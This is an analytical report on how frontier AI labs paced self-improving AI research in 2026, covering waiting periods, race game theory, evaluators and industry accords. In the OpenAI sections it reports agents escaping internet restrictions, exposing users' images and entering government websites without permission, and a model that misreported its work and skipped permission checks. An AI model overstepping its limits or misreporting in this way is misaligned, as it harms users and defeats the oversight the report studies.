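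Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify even the six weeks, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in the prospectus would be legally risky, but adds that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

### How much a waiting period slows research

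A waiting period takes away the newest model, but researchers keep the older ones. Suppose a company is working at 2.0 times its original pace and a new model would raise this to 2.5. In a 14-day wait, its researchers get through 28 days' worth of work at the original pace, when they could have done 35. Once they have the new model, they need 2.8 days to do the missing seven days' worth. In general:

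delay = length of the wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

Amodei proposes that legislation require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. In the same example, a 75-day wait delays progress by 15 days.

| Research speed before and after the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 8.2 days |
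| 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.8 days | 12 days | 15 days | 18 days |
| 2.0 to 4.0 | 7 days | 30 days | 37.5 days | 45 days |

Researchers lose little by waiting after a small improvement and much more after a large one, which suits a safeguard against RSI. The safeguard also gets stronger if models arrive faster. With a new model every 30 days, a 75-day wait would keep researchers two or three models behind the newest.

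Lifland estimates the effect of many such waits in a row. He projects that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

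Amodei's proposals are narrower than that. His proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's own rule covers models that advance the frontier. Ten updates that each raised research speed by 7% would together roughly double it, yet a company could argue that none was significant. The announcement also leaves open whether staff may use an unfinished version of a model while training continues.

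The exemption for safety work gives safety researchers two weeks with a better tool than capabilities researchers have, which slightly offsets the tendency of safety research to fall behind. But the boundary between safety and capabilities work is vague. If a faulty scoring program rewards a model for cheating, repairing it makes the next model safer and probably also more capable. Anthropic would decide for itself whether the repair counted as safety work.

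A wait slows research and also gives people time to examine a model before it helps build another. For that examination, the difference between 14 and 75 days may matter more than it appears to in the table. OpenAI took 69 days from the first message on its agents' message board to trace the Hugging Face attack to them. A 14-day or even a 60-day wait would have ended by then, while a 75-day wait would have had six days left. Anthropic took even longer to notice a gap in one of its filters against misuse. The gap lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is.

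### Objections and Anthropic's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström can hardly find words for how weak he thinks the 14-day rule is. After Amodei's first essay, he compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrects the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, and each brings a 14-day wait, people gain 84 days.

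His calculation is deliberately generous to Anthropic because it assumes that nothing improves during the waits. If each model instead raises research speed by a quarter, as in the step from 2.0 to 2.5, six waits gain only about 17 days, which is close to Lifland's two weeks.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever its competitors do. This follows if stopping Anthropic would delay the disaster, but much less clearly if another company would cause it first.

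Lifland is more positive about the waiting period. He calls the expected delay from the 14-day version "non-negligible" and sees value in a company practising a short wait before it needs a longer one. He disagrees mainly about scale, because he thinks people need many years of slower progress to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He also prefers limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research.

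Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this now or how he would find out he was wrong. The promise has no threshold or test, so it protects people only if Amodei notices his own mistake. Outsiders could at least check a 14-day rule if they had enough access. The embedded evaluators who started work at Anthropic in the autumn would be the obvious people to do this, but thezvi reports that companies are not giving such evaluators full employee access, in order to protect their intellectual property.

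Amodei's defence starts from the claim that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. On those assumptions, the aim is to slow down enough to keep control, and even a short wait prevents a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy practices that Anthropic has shown to be workable. The 14-day rule could encourage this even if it hardly delays anything, because rivals could not easily call it impractical after watching Anthropic follow it for a year.

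Anthropic can also point to a longer delay. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that this and other choices on Amodei's list were substantial sacrifices, though he suspects that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The four-month delay was a much bigger sacrifice than anything in the November announcement. But delaying a release to customers doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research.

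### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down first. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. It continued smaller training runs, partly so that researchers could test safeguards and look for evidence of alignment before resuming the largest one.

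EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and the possibility that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Altman said the pause was in line with OpenAI's commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace its ability to keep models safe. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as writing that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards.

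This is closer to a case of a written threshold restraining a company than anything Anthropic did. The framework calls for halting development at the Critical level, and OpenAI stopped some training when it could not rule that level out. However, it stopped much less than "development". It also acted about a month after the attack, so it is hard to know whether the threshold would have been enough without the embarrassment.

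The second pause followed new incidents in September. An agent doing a search task in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Other agents had accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

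OpenAI spent the first pause, which lasted two weeks, strengthening its research environments and expanding its monitoring, yet within about a month an agent found another way out. The work may still have helped, perhaps by letting OpenAI notice sooner. But two weeks was evidently not enough to find every gap, which is a reason to be cautious about any waiting period whose length a company fixes in advance.

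In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It told the Wall Street Journal that this model was a separate case from the ones whose training it had paused. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper as reporting that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

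Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI plans to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it, so it probably gave up much less than it would have by abandoning the model. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

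### Rules, incidents and judgement

The table separates what prompted each decision from what the company had promised in writing.

| Decision | What prompted it | Whether a written commitment required it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical cyber abilities | Partly; OpenAI had not confirmed the Critical level |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents that got around restrictions | Only a general promise to slow work it cannot safeguard |
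| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and on staying within instructions | No capability threshold covered it |
| Anthropic's threshold determination | Forecasts and the overall pace of research | Yes, though the policy left the judgement to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A decision to raise security and alignment standards | Probably not |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Concern about full RSI | No |

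As far as the public record shows, no company stopped training in 2026 because it had crossed a threshold for self-improvement. Anthropic crossed one but wasn't required to stop. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is much further away, and a cybersecurity threshold influenced its August pause.

The written rules still had some effect. Because Anthropic had named a doubling as its threshold, METR could compare 1.97x with it and tell the public how close the company had been. Altman could also cite a commitment when he explained a costly decision. In both cases, the company had to answer a question because of its rule, and its managers then decided what to do.

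The companies also used their judgement on problems that the rules had missed. A capability threshold would not have caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was that it behaved worse than its predecessor. If Anthropic had done only what its policy required, it would probably have started pretraining in November.

Relying on judgement is weak because the same managers can decide to start again. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress, but it has published no test for whether that progress is enough. It will also be under pressure from its new shareholders. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told them that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the safeguards became good enough or the company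 ran out of patience.

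## How competition between developers changes the problem

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some progress in 2026, and both argued that a company can't give up much more unless its rivals do too. The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the companies think the race is, as a simple hypothetical game illustrates.

### A game for two companies

Two companies are each trying to build an AI system that can improve itself. The first to succeed gets a prize worth 100, unless the race ends in a disaster that hurts them both. Each company can be careful or fast. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 30% if both are. A fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time, and companies that make the same choice each win half the time. For each company:

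expected payoff = (1 − disaster risk) × chance of winning × 100 − disaster risk × cost of disaster

| A company's choice and its rival's | Disaster risk | Payoff if disaster costs 100 | Payoff if disaster costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 5% | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Fast, rival careful | 15% | 53 | 23 |
| Careful, rival fast | 15% | 2 | −28 |
| Fast, rival fast | 30% | 5 | −55 |

Suppose each company loses 100 in a disaster. If its rival is careful, a company gets 53 by going fast and 42.5 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 5 by going fast and 2 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 5 each, although each would get 42.5 if both were careful.

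If a disaster means a loss of 300, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so neither needs a promise from the other. A careful company gets 32.5 instead of 23 when its rival is careful, and loses 28 instead of 55 when its rival is fast.

When the cost is between 120 and 205, a company's best choice depends on what its rival does. At a cost of 150, a company facing a careful rival gains 45.5 by going fast and 40 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the company loses 10 by going fast and 5.5 by being careful. Each company wants to be the only fast one, so each has a reason to rush early and hope the other backs off.

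The companies' beliefs about the danger therefore determine which game they are playing. If they put the loss from a disaster at 100, they need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. If they put it at 300, they need only convincing evidence of the danger. If one company believes the lower figure and the other believes the higher one, the first goes fast, the second stays careful, and the first usually wins. Anthropic gives roughly this outcome as its reason for not pausing alone. But the careful company's restraint still cuts the risk from 30% to 15%.

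The cost in the table is only the company's own share of the harm, so a company could have good commercial reasons to go fast even when nearly everyone else would want it to be careful.

### Why a worried company might still race

Some people at Anthropic think the danger is very high. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In the simple game, people with such beliefs should slow down no matter what their rivals do.

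Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that his former colleagues understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". He said they are racing because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly.

Suppose a company expects its rival to go fast no matter what. As in the first game, the company wins 20% of the time if it is careful and 50% if it goes fast. It believes its own victory would lead to disaster 10% of the time if it had been careful and 20% if it had gone fast, while its rival's victory would lead to disaster 40% of the time. If the company is careful, the total risk of disaster is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%, or 34%. If it goes fast, the risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40%, or 30%, so by its own estimate going fast is safer for the world.

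Suppose instead that the rival is no more dangerous than the company itself, so that its winning would lead to disaster 20% of the time. Racing then raises the total risk from 18% to 20%. The company is right to race only if the chance of disaster after a rival's win is above about 27%. Two equally safe companies that each overestimate the danger from the other would both race, and both would sincerely think they were helping. The argument is hard to accept on a company's word, because people tend to trust themselves more than their competitors, and a company that races for commercial reasons could use the same argument.

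### The precipice model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

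A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If μ is large, the outcome depends mostly on skill. If it is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by cutting corners.

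Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Take the simplest case, where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, three things follow:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
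2. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, because a rival with the same level of safety would otherwise have won.
3. It also makes its own project riskier, which costs it ε/*n*, since this only matters when it wins.

In equilibrium, a team's gain from slightly reducing safety equals its loss, so its safety level is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the importance of skill, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. More teams or more enmity therefore reduce safety, while a larger role for skill increases it.

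Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table applies their formulas with μ = 1, which means the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
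|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, teams can take more risks when they know more about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones, because the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities have neither of these reasons to cut corners.

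These results have exceptions. With low enmity and a small μ, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the table shows for *e* = 0.5. Adding teams can also help when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

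If the model is right, METR's public estimate of Anthropic's pace may have done harm by showing rivals how fast they had to go. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. Companies also already learn a lot about each other from released models, so they can't really create the conditions in the safest column of the table. The practical choice is whether to let rivals check one another's progress or leave them to guess at it.

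### How teams can spend safety on speed

A small extension of the model shows that better safety research doesn't always make a race safer. Two teams with full enmity, μ = 1 and no information each choose *s* = 0.5, and the risk is 50%. A new technique that removes a fifth of the risk from any given lack of precautions would lower the risk to 40% if both teams kept *s* at 0.5.

But the technique makes cutting corners less dangerous, so the teams cut more of them. If *k* is the share of the risk that remains after the technique is applied, the chance of success in equilibrium is *k*μ/(*en*), as long as the teams still take some other precautions. With *k* at 0.8, each team halves its safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 60%. If the technique removes half of the risk, the teams drop all their other precautions, and the risk is 50% again. Only a technique that removes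 more than half of the risk makes the race safer.

Real companies won't follow these equations closely, and they may keep some precautions for legal reasons or because their staff insist. Still, AI monitors could plausibly have this effect. They catch misbehaviour, but they also let a company run thousands more agents than people could supervise. The gain in safety then depends on how much extra work the company hands over to those agents.

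The model can also be too pessimistic, since it treats every precaution as a loss of speed. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, suggested that teams might need to be safe in some respects to be effective. This is true of a coding agent that deletes files or lies about its results, because it wastes its users' time, but much less true of an agent that does excellent work while hiding a dangerous goal. The danger therefore lies in flaws that customers don't notice, since competition will probably lead developers to fix the others.

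### What self-improvement adds

Both models describe a single race, but companies compete repeatedly. In June, Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new AI model roughly every four to six weeks. Repetition makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats in one round can expect its rival to respond in the next.

In a repeated version of the first game, with the loss from a disaster set at 100, both companies start out careful, and each goes fast permanently once it sees the other do so. A company that goes fast first gets 53 in that round and 5 in each later round, instead of 42.5 every round. On average, it gains nothing by this as long as the chance of another round is at least about 22%. If it can hide its speed for two rounds before its rival reacts, that chance has to be at least about 47%.

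Self-improvement could weaken this kind of cooperation by making one round decisive. In Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, describes the reasoning that the first model to improve itself will set off an intelligence explosion and so "might be the last". If there will be no next round, companies can't deter each other by threatening to retaliate in it. Masad doubts that reasoning and expects bottlenecks that take years to solve. But the belief is enough to make companies rush, even if it is wrong.

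A weaker version of the idea is that a lead grows as AI speeds up research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another at the original pace of research, and AI doubles that pace once it reaches a certain level of capability. By the time the rival reaches that level, three months after the leader, the leader has made a further six months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace rises to four times the original, the gap becomes 12 months' worth.

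The follower still reaches each level three months after the leader did, though, so the lead in time hasn't grown. For it to grow, the leader needs something the follower can't get. The leader might use its better models to win customers and buy up scarce chips, or it might discover a method and keep it secret.

Faster progress makes a pause seem to use up more of a developer's lead than it does. If the lead is three months, a six-week pause uses up half of it at any pace. But when the pace doubles, managers who measure the pause in capability rather than time will see the loss double.

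Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the computing power it devotes to internal use of Claude compounds its gains, "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At customer prices, the value of this internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, it passed the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay.

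Those figures show how much Anthropic is betting on the loop, but not that the loop widens its lead. OpenAI also uses its models to build their successors. If both companies speed up equally, each can truthfully tell investors that its pace is rising, even though neither gains on the other.

Competition also makes the methods that drive recursive self-improvement more valuable, so companies have more reason to hide them, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. In June it also limited what its customers could do. *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026) says the company had been secretly degrading its Fable 5 model's answers when users asked for help developing frontier AI. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised, and it now sends such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

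Anthropic says these limits are about safety, and they might slow careless developers. They would also protect its lead, and outsiders again can't tell which reason mattered more. The secret version was worse for trust than the open one, because no rival could know what else Anthropic was doing in secret.

### How small the leads are

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's prospectus on thezvi, writes that the company did struggle against OpenAI in the third quarter, when many users disliked several of Anthropic's models and GPT-6 Astra impressed people. He then considered Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release.

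Customers moved quickly too. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had risen tenfold since early August. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate.

The frontier on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead amounts to about 3.5 points. A single very good model, such as Claude Mythos Preview was for Anthropic, could erase that lead.

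Competitors can also narrow a developer's lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of its better one. This costs much less than discovering everything again. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that Anthropic accused three firms of using its tools in this way. The American Conservative, in an article hostile to Anthropic, says that Moonshot AI allegedly used distillation to bring its open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run, close to the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has published how much of the model's ability, if any, came from copying.

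In the precipice model, such small leads increase the danger, because a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. But they also weaken the argument that a company can't risk slowing down. Anthropic fell behind OpenAI for a few months and then caught up, and its revenue grew throughout. A company that can recover from a run of disappointing models can probably recover from a six-week delay. It might not recover from a delay just before the decisive round, if there is one, and nobody knows how to recognise that moment.

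Competition also affects smaller decisions. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus says the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to stay competitive. It also says safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety.

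Doubling that 6% would leave 88% for everything else instead of 94%, a cut of a little over 6%. That isn't much for a company to give up when its pace has recently doubled. A shortage of good safety researchers, or of experiments worth running, could be a better reason for the low share than a shortage of chips.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can also raise standards, because rivals copy its good practices. The argument goes back to the company's early years. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as doing theoretical work.

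In his second essay on pacing, which thezvi quotes, Amodei explains how recruitment encourages this copying. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Sometimes customers or the media have the same effect.

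He is well placed to see this, but he also has a motive to believe it. Mowshowitz mentions another weakness, that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think the company wants praised. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

Outsiders can check the case of embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside a company. Anthropic promised to let them in and OpenAI soon copied the promise, though both companies have held back full employee-like access. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed within 24 hours when Anthropic's Amodei called for a slower pace. Agreeing is easy, however, and Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told the site that the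 industry's competing incentives could make an actual slowdown unlikely.

Rivals don't copy every practice. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's list of choices that required sacrifice, which includes strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos and support for limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was giving up its own support for those limits. This suggests that companies copy practices that help them recruit and are slower to copy ones that lose them sales or allies. A long pause would be among the most expensive practices, so it is the one rivals are least likely to copy.

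Companies can copy weaker standards as easily as stronger ones. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic to whom Amodei replied, says Anthropic was the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about internal deployment. If Anthropic's good example influences other companies, this framework may influence them too.

Calvin's list also includes "you can't do safety from second place", but Mowshowitz says Amodei admits that a company can race to the top from second or joint first. If so, a company in close second would have less reason to hurry, and the leader would have slightly less reason to extend its lead.

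### The critics' statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement called "MisAnthropic". Its central charge, quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), is that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI, including the loss of human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

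At least 80 people signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the campaign attracted both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. That makes the complaint harder to dismiss as one faction's view, but it also means the signatories don't agree on a remedy.

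The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while "quietly" weakening its commitments, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026). Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published the new policy with its reasons and newspapers covered the change.

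Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, made a sharper charge of hypocrisy, saying that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of uncontrollable systems while "in private" they race ahead and boast to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". He is right about the substance, though the prospectus passage that Business Standard quotes uses the phrase "leadership position" instead. Mint reports that the filing also calls the process a "virtuous cycle".

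He is wrong about the secrecy, since anyone can read a prospectus. The same filing warns investors that self-improvement could copy flaws into future models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that models might arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Future of Life Institute gives a better example of private enthusiasm, a leaked 2023 investor presentation that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

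Anthropic has told the public and its investors about both the advantage and the danger, though with different emphasis. Its prospectus also says the company expects its safety work to let it "responsibly realise substantially more leverage from Claude". Investors who read this will reasonably expect more automation of research.

Tegmark also calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies. The public evidence can't support a ranking, because METR has measured the acceleration only at Anthropic, while OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher. A company that lets outsiders measure it will attract more criticism than one that doesn't, which could discourage others from opening their records.

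Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece against restrictions on AI, argues that both Anthropic and the people who signed the statement want a small group to control the technology, and that stopping would hand the future to China. The piece dismisses extreme risks as nonsense, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes them seriously. But it identifies a gap in the case for Anthropic stopping alone, since someone else would continue.

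Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, partly fills that gap. He wants Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and push for binding legislation that makes its competitors stop too. In the game where a disaster means a loss of 100, a company's payoff against a fast rival would fall from 5 to 2 if it stopped alone, but rise to 42.5 if it also got the rival to stop. Anthropic can stop on its own at any time, but it needs a government to bind its competitors.

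## Rules and agreements that bind more than one company

In 2026, companies and governments tried or proposed several ways to bind the whole industry. These differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, and whether they cover a company's internal use of AI for research, where recursive self-improvement takes place.

### Joint statements

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which didn't commit their employers to anything. The statement refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The signatories wanted government support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to AI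 Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

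Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call the same day. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic of recent discussions at OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product.

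Amodei suggested that a shared limit could work through a system of checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit. A model that reaches a certain capability couldn't advance until its developer provided evidence of specific safety properties. The capability might be breaking into software unaided at a certain success rate. The other chief executives agreed only with the general idea and didn't name a capability, a success rate or a date, so their promise is too vague for any of them to break.

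### Embedded evaluators

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four organisations.

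| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six METR employees | METR, Transluce, Goodfire and a six-person team from Apollo Research, which stays for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Different for each assessor, and may include unfinished models, source code and training data |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and limits on which staff some assessors may talk to |
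| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings about risk but can require narrow redactions | Assessors plan public reports, and Apollo Research may explain the limits on its work |

METR's access at Anthropic is close to what Amodei promised, but it excludes model architecture. An evaluator who can't see the architecture will struggle to verify Anthropic's new check on whether a major algorithmic advance makes a model harder to monitor.

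Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

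OpenAI's arrangement falls further short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had pledged. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI's own record supports her, because one of its teams saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May, weeks before the company's leaders understood it. An outsider might have learned of this from a conversation or an internal message.

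OpenAI replies that there are no established standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. It also lets assessors ask to speak to other staff. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The examination should help reveal whether training encourages models to misbehave. It won't measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, so outsiders still won't be able to compare OpenAI's acceleration with Anthropic's.

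The right to discuss limits publicly is valuable because it lets an evaluator warn people that a company is hiding something important, even if the evaluator can't reveal what. METR used this right in November to publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see where its conclusions depended on trust. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

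The comparison with banks leaves out that the law gives bank supervisors their access and powers, and that a bank can't choose a more agreeable supervisor. AI evaluators work inside companies by invitation, and they can report a problem but can't order a company to fix it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is supposed to have four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements.

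The accord partly covers internal use because companies are expected to monitor their models during training as well as after release, but it doesn't limit the pace of research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass their audits under very different standards. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could gradually reduce this problem.

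The accord has probably had some effect. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026) finds this claim plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention the stronger pledge Altman made two weeks before the accord. A shared minimum can raise a careless company's standards, but it can also give a more ambitious company an excuse to do less.

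An executive order that Trump signed in June asks for about a month of government access to advanced models before their publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That gives officials time to look for dangerous cyber abilities, but the developer's staff could use the model to build its successor throughout the month.

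### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

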